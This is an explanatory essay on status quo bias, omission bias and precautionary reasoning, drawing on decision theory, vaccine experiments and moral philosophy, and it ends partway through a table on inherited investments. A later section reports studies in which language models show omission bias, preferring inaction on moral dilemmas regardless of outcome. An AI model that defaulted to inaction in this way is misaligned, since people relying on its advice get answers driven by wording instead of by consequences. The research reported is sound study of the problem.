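# Status quo bias, omission bias and the reversal test in precautionary reasoning

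## Precaution and the cost of doing nothing

Precautionary reasoning favors holding back from an activity that might do serious harm until its effects are clearer. It is common in environmental law, drug regulation and debates about new technology, and it often treats not acting as the safe option. This can reflect two biases. Status quo bias is an unjustified preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Omission bias is an unjustified tendency to prefer or excuse harm from inaction over equal or smaller harm from action. Philosophers devised the reversal test to expose status quo bias. Under this test, anyone who thinks that both raising and lowering some quantity would be bad has to explain why its present value is best, or give some other reason for keeping it. Not acting is sometimes the safer choice, but it is hard to tell when.

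Benjamin Franklin faced a choice of this kind in 1736. Smallpox epidemics recurred in colonial America, and parents could have a child inoculated, which meant infecting the child on purpose. CHOP's *Ben Franklin* explains that the procedure usually caused a mild case of smallpox, followed by lifelong immunity. It also killed some children. According to ZME Science, Franklin intended to inoculate his son Francis once the boy had recovered from diarrhoea, but Francis caught smallpox first. He died on 21 November, aged four, as TIME records. In his autobiography, Franklin addressed parents who refused inoculation because they could never forgive themselves if a child died of it. He wrote that his own case showed "the regret may be the same either way", so they should choose the safer course.

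### Acts, omissions and two kinds of status quo

Inoculating Francis would have been an act, an intervention that changes what happens. Waiting was an omission, which means not intervening when one could have. Such an omission is a choice, with consequences like any other choice.

The phrase "status quo" can mean the existing state, which is how things are now, or the default course, which is what will happen if nobody intervenes. The two often coincide, but they differ when a hurricane is approaching. Kaivanto and Kwon (2015), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch*, cite a 1972 decision analysis of whether the US government should seed hurricanes with silver iodide to weaken them. While the storm is still at sea, the existing state is an undamaged coast, and the default course is that the storm wrecks part of it. Wanting to keep the status quo is therefore a reason to seed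 the storm if "status quo" means the existing state, and a reason not to if it means the default course.

The same case shows why governments might avoid acting even when acting would reduce the total damage. Seeding a storm changes who gets hurt, and the government becomes answerable for losses that nobody would have been blamed for had the storm been left alone. The 1972 analysts included this in their calculations as a "government responsibility cost". The law makes a similar distinction. Kaivanto and Kwon note that under common law a bystander may watch a child drown without liability, while a rescuer who bungles the attempt may have to pay for the injuries; continental civil law makes it a crime not to help. The distinction between act and omission therefore has moral and legal standing in some places, and a preference for omission is not automatically a mistake. It becomes omission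 bias when knowledge, intent and outcome are the same for the act and the omission, and no other reason justifies treating them differently.

### The weak and the strong principle

The precautionary principle has at least twenty definitions, and they are not compatible with one another. They range roughly from weak to strong.

The weak version of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty does not justify refusing to regulate. Its standard wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's 1992 environment conference. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not cite a lack of "full scientific certainty" as grounds for putting off cost-effective protective measures. This wording takes costs into account but does not specify who bears the burden of proof.

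Under the strong precautionary principle, an activity that may cause serious harm should stay restricted until someone shows it to be safe. An early official version appears in the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982), which passed by 111 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions. For activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature, the *Charter* requires proponents to show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and adds that "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Because the effects of anything new are rarely fully understood, the second requirement would usually block such activities when they are new, without their benefits being weighed against their harms.

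In 2002 an environmental campaigner gave the US Senate an even stricter version of the precautionary principle, saying that activities with uncertain but significant risks should stop "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Kaivanto and Kwon point out that, read literally, this requires a 100% standard of proof.

### Sunstein's argument that the strong principle forbids everything

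The best-known objection to the strong principle comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that it gives no direction because it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". The strong principle rules out any option that carries some risk to health or the environment, and in a serious dispute every option does. Earlier critics had usually objected that the principle was too expensive.

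Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, describes three ways a restriction can do harm. It can remove a benefit, as when the strict testing that keeps bad drugs off the market also delays good ones, and patients die waiting for them. It can introduce a substitute risk, as when manufacturers replace asbestos with materials that also cause cancer. Finally, its cost alone can do harm, because poorer people tend to be less healthy.

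Sunstein illustrates the problem with arsenic in American drinking water. Under the old limit of 50 parts per billion, the worst case was more than a hundred deaths a year. Tightening the limit to 10 parts would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close some local water companies and push their customers onto private wells with far more arsenic in them. The expense itself might also lead to deaths. On a low estimate, one person dies for roughly every $7 million that regulation takes out of the economy, so Sunstein reckons that $200 million could lead to as many as thirty deaths. He does not vouch for the figure, and the other estimates he cites, of $15 million and $50 million per death, would reduce it to about thirteen or four. But the strong principle applies wherever serious harm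 is plausible, even if the figures are uncertain, and here serious harm is plausible whether or not the limit is tightened. In a later essay, *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein (2008) writes that the principle "condemns the very steps that it requires".

A defender might reply that the strong principle is about activities, and that doing nothing is not an activity. This removes the contradiction, but only by assuming that harm from an omission does not count, which is the point in dispute. The reply also leaves it unclear who is acting, since a company that sells a new drug acts, and so does a government that bans it. The defender can forbid the sale and allow the ban only by describing the ban as merely a return to how things were.

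Still, people who invoke the principle do not seem paralysed, and they generally know exactly what they want to restrict. Sunstein thinks this is because they consider only some of the risks, and that which ones they consider depends on familiar features of human psychology. People worry more about risks that are easy to picture. They fear air travel more than summer heat, although a single heat wave in Chicago in 1995 killed over five hundred people, and they buy more earthquake insurance after an earthquake, then less as the memory fades. People also give losses more weight than gains of the same size. They see a new drug's side effects as a loss, but see the cures it would have brought as a missed gain, if they notice them at all. Sunstein calls this a form of status quo bias.

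Sunstein also points to the belief that nature is benign and that danger comes mostly from human interference. In a survey he cites, 85% of toxicologists rejected the claim that natural chemicals are generally less harmful than man-made ones. Another work he cites attributes only 25 of the 1,265 annual cancer deaths from radiation in England to human sources. He adds that people focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is, and that they overlook a regulation's knock-on effects.

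This explanation is plausible, though most of the evidence comes from general research on judgement, not from studies of people applying the precautionary principle. Explaining why people hold a belief also doesn't show that the belief is wrong. Somebody may fear a new pesticide because it is new and easy to picture, and be right to fear it. Sunstein accepts that some extra caution about new risks makes sense, because nobody can yet estimate their probability, but he argues that people's actual fear goes well beyond that.

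Sunstein also takes seriously a practical defence of the precautionary principle. Governments were slow to respond to tobacco and asbestos, partly because people discount distant dangers and partly because industries can exploit scientific doubt. A rule that leans too far towards restriction might correct for that, and he accepts that it sometimes does. But health is often at stake on both sides, as it is in drug testing, and in those cases there is no reason to expect a general lean towards restriction to give the right answer.

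### The decision threshold

Sunstein urges regulators to look at all the risks, but he offers no rule to replace the one he rejects. Elementary decision theory has one for the simplest case. Suppose an activity is harmful with probability p. If people go ahead with it and it is harmful, the loss is H. If a government restricts it and it would have been harmless, the loss is C, the value of the cures, crops or power that people went without.

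Allowing the activity then has an expected loss of p × H. Restricting it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. Restriction is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × C,

and moving the terms that contain p to one side gives

p > C / (C + H).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability of harm above which restricting the activity has a better expected result than allowing it. For the calculation to be correct, H must be the net loss averted when the danger is real, which is the loss the restriction would prevent minus any losses the restriction itself would cause.

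The formula comes from medicine. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) say that a doctor who is uncertain of a diagnosis should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit goes to a patient who has the disease and the harm to one who does not. With restriction in place of treatment, this becomes C / (C + H). They credit the rule to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds the option of a risky diagnostic test, which produces two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. The test is worth its risk only in between. The theory can therefore justify waiting in order to learn something, but waiting with no prospect of learning is the same as choosing not to treat.

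If a technology would kill 1,000 people if harmful, and restricting it would lead to 10 deaths if it were harmless, then restriction leads to fewer expected deaths only when the probability of harm is above 10 / 1,010, or about 1%. At a probability of 2%, allowing the technology leads to 20 expected deaths and restricting it leads to 9.8, so restriction is better. At 0.5%, the figures are 5 and 9.95, so allowing it is better. This calculation is largely compatible with a precautionary attitude, since it supports restricting a technology that is 98% likely to be harmless.

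The rule also makes the burden of proof a matter of degree. With a threshold of 1%, proponents must show that safety is at least 99% probable. If H and C were equal, the balance of probabilities would be enough. Requiring 99.8%, the strictest courtroom standard Kaivanto and Kwon mention, would make sense if a missed danger were about 500 times as bad as a needless restriction.

Taken literally, the strong principle sets the threshold at zero, because it restricts wherever there is any real chance of serious harm. The formula gives a threshold of zero in only two cases. One is when C is set to zero, which ignores the cost of going without the technology. Sunstein's psychological account describes how people do this without noticing. The other is when H grows without limit. Then p × H exceeds any finite cost, however small p is, and the formula always favours restriction. This is the argument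 from ruin, where ruin means an irrecoverable loss such as extinction, and it is the most serious defence of the strong principle.

The argument from ruin works only while the loss on the other side stays finite. If restriction might also end in ruin, because the technology would have prevented some other catastrophe, then both expected losses are infinite and the rule gives no answer. The threshold depends on the ratio of H to C, which is undefined when both are infinite. Imagining both losses growing together does not settle the matter, because the threshold stays near 1% at every size if H is always 100 times C, and at 50% if H equals C. Choosing in such a case requires comparing the probabilities, the sizes of the losses, or both.

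Often nobody knows what p is. Sunstein considers whether the precautionary principle might then be a clumsy form of the minimax rule, under which a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example above, minimax would restrict the technology whatever the value of p, since 1,000 deaths are worse than 10. It does at least count the harm done by restriction. But it directs resources to the dangers people understand least, and it too gives no guidance when both options have the same worst case. Sunstein adds that ignorance about p is often temporary, and that learning more may be better than reacting to the worst case.

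### Evidence, false alarms and misses

In practice p depends on evidence, and Kaivanto and Kwon argue that the precautionary principle's real role is in how that evidence is judged. By convention, scientists call an effect significant only if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no effect. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed this threshold in the 1920s, largely because it was convenient, and published tables that used it. It keeps the false alarm rate at 5% no matter how much harm would result from missing a real danger. That may suit a journal, but a regulator who uses the same threshold will leave harmful products on the market until the evidence against them is strong.

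Kaivanto and Kwon turn instead to signal detection theory, a body of statistics for making yes-or-no decisions from noisy readings. Picture a measurement that tends to come out higher for harmful activities than for harmless ones, with a good deal of overlap. The regulator has to choose a cut-off and restrict everything above it. A lower cut-off catches more of the harmful activities and also stops more of the harmless ones. To minimise the expected loss, the regulator should restrict when the evidence is more than

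[(1 − p) / p] × [C / H]

times as likely to come from a harmful activity as from a harmless one, where p is now the probability of harm before the evidence comes in. This is the decision threshold in another form: restricting under this rule is the same as restricting whenever the updated probability exceeds C / (C + H).

The table applies their formula to the earlier example, with p at 2%, H at 1,000 deaths and C at 10. The average readings for harmful and harmless activities are a fifth of a standard deviation apart when the evidence is "poor" and two standard deviations apart when it is "good".

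| Evidence | Cut-off | Harmless activities restricted | Harmful activities caught | Expected deaths per activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 5% convention | 5% | 7% | 19.0 |
| Poor | Cost-minimising | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 9.8 |
| Good | 5% convention | 5% | 64% | 7.7 |
| Good | Cost-minimising | 26% | 91% | 4.3 |

When the evidence is poor, the best policy is to restrict practically everything of this kind and ignore the study results. Kaivanto and Kwon call this the corner solution, and they argue that the weak principle is a rule of thumb for reaching it without doing the mathematics. (With the bell-shaped curves they use, the best cut-off only approaches "restrict everything" as long as C is above zero, but the practical difference is negligible.) The table also shows that better evidence cuts the expected deaths by more than half, by letting about three-quarters of the harmless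 activities through. A regulator who kept following the rule of thumb and restricting everything would lose that gain.

By the same reasoning, the strong principle has no such justification, because its wording ignores the cost of restriction. Kaivanto and Kwon say they can reproduce it only by adding psychological factors to the model, chiefly omission bias. To someone outside an industry, launching a new product is the act, so harm from it weighs more, which inflates H and lowers the threshold. To someone inside, launching products is normal and the ban is the act, so the bias inflates C instead and raises the threshold. This would explain why campaigners who apply the principle to a new product rarely apply it to the ban, which they see as keeping things as they were.

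It would also explain why, in the debate over collapsing honeybee colonies, people invoke the precautionary principle against one class of new insecticides, the neonicotinoids. The US Department of Agriculture lists many contributing causes, including parasites, disease, lost habitat and intensive farming, but the insecticides are the one that looks like somebody's deliberate act.

Some people go further and hold what psychologists call protected values, which they refuse to trade for anything else. For an environmentalist who regards every species as sacrosanct, H is infinite and the threshold is zero. For an industrialist who feels the same way about free enterprise, C is infinite and the threshold is one, so no probability of harm short of certainty would justify a ban. Both reach a definite answer because each treats only one of the two losses as infinite.

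Kaivanto and Kwon built this part of the model to fit disputes whose pattern they already knew, and they present no new data. They also choose which event each party sees as the act, which gives them a good deal of freedom in fitting the model. Experiments independently support omission bias, the model's main psychological assumption. Many of them are about vaccines, where the choice is close to the one Franklin faced.

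## A vaccine that can kill: the evidence for omission bias

### The hypothetical child

Psychologists turned Franklin's choice into a standard experiment by specifying the probabilities. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) told students about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it completely but has side effects that kill some children. The students had to say how many deaths from the vaccine, per 10,000 children, they would accept. To minimize total deaths, they should have accepted any number up to 9.

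In the first experiment, 53 undergraduates gave the highest risk at which the government should make the vaccine compulsory. Only 9% answered 9 or 10, and 57% answered between 1 and 8. Another 23% would accept no vaccine deaths, which means they would rather let ten children die of the disease than have the vaccine kill one.

Some of these answers might reflect confusion about the numbers or a habit of picking the middle of a scale. But Ritov and Baron also asked the same students to suppose that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway. The death toll at each level of risk was the same as before, yet 47% now accepted the maximum of 9, and 68% accepted a higher risk than they had originally. Evidently many students thought it worse for the vaccine to kill a child who would otherwise have lived than for a child to die for lack of it. Raising the price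 of the vaccine fivefold made almost no difference.

Some students may simply have disliked compulsion. In the second experiment, 24 students considered both a law requiring vaccination and whether to vaccinate an imaginary one-year-old of their own. The disease was now a flu with the same death rate. On average, the highest vaccine death rate they would accept was 5.8 in 10,000 for the law and 5.5 in 10,000 for their own child, which is not a significant difference. They also considered several variations, including the four below the basic case in this table.

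| Version of the story | Highest acceptable deaths per 10,000, own child | Highest acceptable deaths per 10,000, law |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Only some children are susceptible to dying of the flu | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Only some children are susceptible to dying of the vaccine | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| The same, with a body chemical as the cause | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| The vaccine has no side effects but sometimes fails | 7.1 | 6.8 |

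In the third row, 100 of every 10,000 children are susceptible to the vaccine's side effects and the others are in no danger, but parents cannot find out which group their child is in. A child's overall chance of dying from the vaccine is therefore the same as in the basic case. Even so, 12 students became less willing to vaccinate and only 2 became more willing. When students read that the susceptible children were susceptible because they had too much of a certain chemical in their bodies, 10 lowered their answer further and none raised it.

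Ritov and Baron tested two explanations for this that did not involve bias. The first was that the students suspected a determined parent could get a test. The researchers told 22 more students that the test works only at birth and did not exist when their child was born. Even then, 8 were less willing to vaccinate and 1 was more willing. The second was that the students assumed their own child was in the susceptible group. If so, a group in which 10% of children would die should have frightened them far more than a larger group in which 1% would die. In an experiment with 40 people, the two had about the same effect.

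Ritov and Baron's preferred explanation is that people feel they ought to find out a missing fact before they act, even when they have no way to do so. The feeling seems to apply only to acts. In a third experiment with 30 students, 18 were less likely to vaccinate when they heard that a group was susceptible to the vaccine, and 3 were more likely. When the group was susceptible to the flu instead, 8 were less likely and 10 more likely. Precautionary arguments often appeal to unanswered questions about a new technology, and waiting makes sense if an answer is coming. Most of these students became less likely to vaccinate because of a question that nobody could answer, while an equally unanswerable question about the flu had no consistent effect.

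The most dramatic figures come from the experiment with 40 people, who wrote down how many children in 100,000 would have to die of the flu before they would vaccinate. When the vaccine killed 10, their average answer was 2,584, more than 250 times as many. When it killed 1,000, the average was 10,693, about eleven times as many. Ritov and Baron call this "an immense omission bias", but an average of 40 answers is sensitive to outliers, since a single answer of 100,000 would raise it by 2,500.

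It is also hard to tell how common the bias is. Ritov and Baron write that most of their subjects showed no bias, which fits poorly with their first experiment, where four-fifths accepted less risk than they should have. The groups were small, and the subjects were not deciding about real children.

### From imagined children to real parents

Baron also ran a broader set of experiments with Mark Spranca and Elisa Minsk, published in 1991 as *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*. In one of their stories, a club tennis player called John is due to play the professional Ivan Lendl in a final, and knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one version, John recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In another, Ivan orders the dressing unprompted and John says nothing. In both versions, John hopes the pepper will make Ivan ill, and it does. Many subjects judged a harmful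 act such as the recommendation morally worse than the matching omission.

The same researchers asked about a treatment that cures a disease but kills 15% of patients, when the disease itself kills 20%. Ritov and Baron report that subjects refused the treatment in 13% of cases because they did not want to be responsible for causing deaths. When the treatment was the more dangerous option, they chose it in only 2% of cases. It made no difference whether they imagined themselves as a doctor, a public-health official or the patient.

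*Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (Asch, Baron and colleagues, 1994) reports a postal survey of real parents. It went to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had printed articles for and against the vaccine for pertussis, or whooping cough. Of the 103 who replied, 43 had refused the vaccine for their children or said they would. These parents tended to show more omission bias than the others on questions designed to detect it. They were also more likely to believe that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating, which would explain their refusal even without omission bias.

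Readers of a magazine that covers vaccine controversies are not typical parents, and people who have already refused a vaccine may answer test questions in a way that fits that choice. Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020), in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, note that answers to hypothetical questions also predicted vaccination behaviour in a prospective study, where the questions came first, which makes the second worry less serious. Sherman, Vallen and colleagues (2021) found that parents with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority. But these parents also trusted medical providers less, which could by itself explain the lower priority.

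### Connolly and Reb's objection

The decision researchers Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb challenged this line of work in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions* (2003). They found "no convincing evidence" that a general omission bias plays any important role in decisions about vaccines.

Their doubt about the omission comes partly from two follow-up studies, in which few respondents who explained their choice mentioned action or inaction as such. But people may not describe their reasons in those terms. When Ritov and Baron asked students in a pilot study why they would not vaccinate, many of the answers were about responsibility. One student wrote of feeling more responsible for a child who died of the vaccine than for one who died without it, and added, "sounds strange, I know". This student is distinguishing between an act and an omission without using either word.

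Connolly and Reb asked people to compare the symptoms of a disease with the same symptoms as side effects of a vaccine. Jiménez and colleagues report that 60% rated the two as equally serious and only 8% rated the side effects as worse. The symptoms were vague (one was "feeling horrible"). But a later study used 13 specific symptoms, and for 9 of them, more people put the symptom in a milder category when it came from a disease than when it came from a vaccine. Jiménez and colleagues then tested 202 women, who imagined that their one-year-old had either vaccine side effects or a preventable disease. The women rated the severity of 24 symptoms and later tried to recall them. Neither the ratings nor the memories depended on the cause.

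These results are good evidence that people don't think a fever is worse because a vaccine caused it. People could still show omission bias, because a parent can regard two fevers as equally bad and still feel more to blame for the one the injection caused.

Connolly and Reb's objection to the method is harder to answer. They argue that working out the highest acceptable death rate is a difficult and unnatural task, and that it would be better to ask people whether they would vaccinate. Spranca, Minsk and Baron posed a much simpler choice, between the treatment that kills 15% of patients and the disease that kills 20%, and only 13% of the responses showed the bias. The gap between that and the four-fifths in Ritov and Baron's first experiment suggests that the answer scale exaggerates the bias, though the stories also differ in other ways.

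Connolly and Reb also questioned the design of many of the early experiments, in which each person saw both the act and the omission. The contrast might have prompted people to draw a distinction they would not otherwise have made. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) describes Baron and Ritov's reply. Baron and Ritov doubted that the bias would disappear when people were aware of the comparison, and they defended showing both versions because this holds intention constant. Someone who reads the two tennis stories side by side can see that John wants the same thing in each.

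### Replication and meta-analysis

Jamison and colleagues tested this objection. They published their plan, then repeated the first experiment of Spranca, Minsk and Baron with 313 American participants. This time, each participant saw only the act or only the omission in each story. Besides the tennis story, they used one about Ellen, who sees a car accident and either lies to the police or stays silent to protect the driver at fault.

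Participants who read about an act still rated the behaviour as more immoral than those who read about an omission did, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations in the two stories. They also assigned more responsibility for it, by 0.40 to 0.53 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call effects of this size moderate. The asymmetry therefore does not depend on people seeing both versions.

However, participants also thought that the person who acted intended the harm more than the person who stayed silent did. Baron and Ritov wanted to avoid this problem by showing both versions. Some of the harsher judgement may be a reasonable inference about character, because someone willing to recommend the dressing is perhaps more determined to win than someone who keeps quiet.

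*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2021), a meta-analysis, pooled 49 effects from 21 samples in 13 articles. The average difference between acts and omissions was 0.45 standard deviations (g = 0.45), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14, a very small effect, to 0.77, a large one. Tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive findings and leave out null ones, gave mixed results, but the effect survived most of the corrections. The estimate also seems sensitive to the method of analysis, since an earlier summary of the project, Yeung's *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, put it at 0.80, also from 21 samples.

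The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions, which matters because precautionary reasoning is about what to do. There is fairly solid evidence that people condemn a harmful act more than a harmful omission, but weaker evidence that they will accept a greater risk to avoid acting. Much of that weaker evidence relies on the answer scales that Connolly and Reb criticised.

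### Why harm from an act seems worse

Many people who excuse an omission say it caused nothing. In their view, the flu killed the child and the parent merely failed to prevent it. In the table above, students accepted about 7 deaths per 10,000 with a vaccine that sometimes fails, but fewer than 6 with one that has fatal side effects. A child who dies after a failed vaccination dies of the flu, not of anything the parent did.

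People also tend to judge an act more harshly when it causes harm more directly. Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, repeated an experiment in which an official wants to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next liver for transplant. The official can lower the man's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. Both options have the same effect on the queue, but on average people judged lowering the man's score to be worse. The original researchers had also found that omission bias is weaker when the act causes harm only indirectly. Both findings suggest that people respond to a chain of causes leading from the agent to the victim, and that an omission seems better because it lacks that chain.

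Blame gives people and companies a practical reason to avoid acting, even if they have no omission bias. Sherman and colleagues note that parents expect to be morally at fault if their child suffers side effects. The law can strengthen that expectation, as it can for the governments and bystanders in the previous section. Ritov and Baron compare two polio vaccines. The Sabin vaccine occasionally causes polio. The Salk vaccine does not, but it sometimes fails to prevent the disease. The Sabin vaccine was safer overall, but courts held its manufacturer liable for the cases it caused, while nobody had sued the maker of the Salk vaccine. In 1987 the only American manufacturer of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis was setting aside 70% of the price to cover lawsuits.

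Regret is the most familiar explanation, and Franklin had it in mind when he wrote to parents who could never forgive themselves. In 1982 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people expect to regret a bad result more if it follows from action than from inaction. Jamison and colleagues expected the same result in their replication, but they found slightly more regret for the omission, by 0.19 to 0.26 standard deviations. The characters in their stories meant to do harm, and participants who saw more intent behind the harm also expected less regret. The result may therefore not apply to a parent who means well, but it does undermine the idea that regret explains omission bias in every case.

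The remaining explanation is that people judge outcomes against what they treat as normal. If doing nothing is the reference point, a death from the vaccine looks like a loss and a death it would have prevented looks only like a missed gain, as in Sunstein's example of new drugs. The bias should then weaken or reverse for people whose job is to act, and there is some support for that. Ritov and Baron mention an earlier study in which people showed the opposite bias when the decision-maker held a position of responsibility, and the meta-analysis found signs that a person's role makes a difference. But doing the normal thing often also preserves the status quo, so these experiments cannot always separate omission bias from status quo bias.

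### Doing harm and allowing it

Calling the preference a bias assumes that the difference between an act and an omission does not matter in itself. Many moral philosophers think it does, and that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Philippa Foot illustrated this with two rescues. In the first, you are driving to save five people from drowning and pass one person who will die unless you stop. In the second, you can reach the five only by driving over a person trapped on the road. Most people think you should drive on in the first case but not in the second, although in both cases driving on means that one person dies and five live. Foot argued that the trapped person's right not to be killed is stronger than the other person's claim to be helped.

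Warren Quinn (1989) argues that the claim should be stronger because your body and your life would not really be your own if other people were free to injure or kill you whenever that did more good overall. Fiona Woollard similarly argues in *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015) that people need protection both from harm that others impose on them and from unlimited demands to give up what is theirs for other people's benefit. A strict rule against doing harm protects them from the first, and a less strict rule against allowing harm protects them from the second.

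Shelly Kagan rejects the moral distinction between acts and omissions in *The Limits of Morality* (1989). He argues that its defenders have not found a way to draw the line that both fits their judgements about cases and explains why the line should matter morally. Ritov and Baron make a similar complaint. One proposed difference is that there are many more ways of not doing something than of doing it, but it is hard to see why that should affect how wrong either is. They add that defenders of the distinction rely on intuitions when the question is whether those intuitions are correct.

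Ritov and Baron base their own argument on what the people at risk would want. Suppose you must either kill five people or let ten die, with the victims drawn at random from the same population either way. Everyone is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so everyone would prefer you to act. If you refuse because you would regret acting more, you put your feelings ahead of their lives, which Ritov and Baron call a kind of selfishness.

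One can accept this argument about vaccines and still think that Foot's two rescues differ. In a 1988 article, Kagan himself warned against drawing general conclusions from matched pairs of stories. Even if an act and an omission are equally wrong in one pair, the distinction between acting and omitting may matter in other circumstances.

Quinn and Woollard want to prevent one person from being sacrificed for others, but a parent choosing for one child is not sacrificing anybody. If the vaccine kills 9 in 10,000, the same child has a 9 in 10,000 chance of dying with it and a 10 in 10,000 chance without it, and no other person's rights bear on the choice. A parent also has a strong duty to protect the child, so "I only allowed the death" is a poor excuse. The case for calling the preference for inaction a bias is clearest for the patient in the treatment experiment, who chooses a 20% risk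 of death over a 15% risk when nobody else is affected.

The case for compulsory vaccination is less clear, because the children whom the vaccine kills are mostly not the ones it saves. Ritov and Baron answer that, before anyone is vaccinated, every child has a better chance of surviving with the law than without it. This is a good answer if all children face the same risk, but a weaker one if some are especially susceptible to the vaccine. If 9 deaths from the vaccine fall within a group of 100 children, each child in that group has a 9% chance of dying from it, compared with 0.1% from the flu if the flu risk is the same for everyone. No parent can tell whether their child is in the group, but the government knows that it is exposing some children to this danger for the benefit of the rest.

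If the students had been reasoning this way, they should have been more reluctant to support the law than to vaccinate their own child, especially when the story included a susceptible group. The table shows no such pattern. With only 24 students, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed, but they seem to have been about equally reluctant to cause a death whether or not one child bore a risk for the sake of others.

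### Omission bias in language models

People also ask AI chatbots for advice on moral and medical choices, and a model trained on human writing may have picked up human biases. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in the journal *PNAS* that language models showed a stronger omission bias than people did. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *OMIT the Action* that the test used 13 pairs of stories and models from a few families.

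Lee and colleagues built a larger test on the same principle. In one of their stories, a driver has hit a deer, leaving it badly injured and suffering, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether the driver should tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether the driver should intervene to stop it. A model whose answers depend only on whether the deer should die will answer yes to one question and no to the other. If a model answers no to both, the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second, and the answers have in common only that the driver does nothing. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and two yes answers as action bias.

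They began with 657 pairs of this kind and kept 218 that seemed especially likely to bring out the bias. To choose them, they had a language model answer as a supporter of each of five moral theories, such as utilitarianism, and selected the pairs on which the answers for at least two theories consistently favored opposite outcomes. They then tested eight models without giving them a role to play. The number after most of the model names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

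| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Same outcome preferred both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

The larger model in each of the three families showed less omission bias than the smaller one. Three pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the models may differ in their training as well as their size. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias but by far the most action bias, so its answers still depended on the wording in 29% of cases.

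These percentages overstate how often the bias would appear in ordinary use, because Lee and colleagues selected the stories to provoke it. The average was about 30% on the selected stories, but only 17% on a random sample of all 657 and 12% on a sample of those left out. Also, the answer that means doing nothing is always "no", so a model inclined to say no would get the same score as one that preferred inaction. A fixed habit of saying no would not explain why the rate is so much higher on contested stories, but an inclination to say no when in doubt might.

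None of the eight models is among the most capable of 2026, but in a supplementary test of five frontier models, the selected stories again produced more omission bias than random ones.

Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by changing the instructions in four ways. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering lowered the average rate of omission bias, and so did asking it to state a moral principle and then apply it. Both methods also increased action bias, so part of the improvement came from replacing one inconsistency with another. Asking a model to give a provisional answer, argue against it and then answer again made omission bias worse on average, as did asking it to imagine the story with the opposite default. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that initially leans towards inaction may use the extra reasoning to justify inaction.

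Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, also found that instructions can backfire. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B for thirty judgement biases, among others. Telling the models to think carefully and consider only the facts lowered their accuracy on the judgement questions by 4.4 percentage points. The study classed omission bias with status quo bias as one category of judgement bias, but its main results are for judgement biases as a whole, so they do not show how strong omission bias was. Huang and colleagues then shifted the internal activity of the two open models, Llama and Qwen, away from a pattern associated with biased reasoning while the models were producing answers. This cut biased answers by 26 to 32% across all the kinds of bias tested. Llama's performance on other tasks hardly changed, but correcting Qwen's judgement biases lowered its scores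 on other tasks by as much as 19 percentage points.

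## Health plans and power contracts: the evidence for status quo bias

The first studies of status quo bias tested whether people are more likely to choose an option because they already have it. They were not designed to separate this bias from omission bias.

### The inherited portfolio

For *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave a questionnaire to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard, mostly first-year business students. In one question, the students had to imagine inheriting money from a great-uncle and choose between four investments. Shares in a moderate-risk company had a 50% chance of rising by 30% within a year and a 30% chance of falling by 20%. Shares in a high-risk company might double or lose 40%. Treasury bills returned an almost certain 9%, and municipal bonds returned 6% free of tax.

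Each student read only one version of the problem. Some read that the great-uncle had left them cash. Others read that he had already put much of the money into one of the four investments, and that the taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant.

| Investment | Chosen when already held | Chosen when the inheritance was cash | Chosen when another investment was already held |
|---|---|---|---|
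| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

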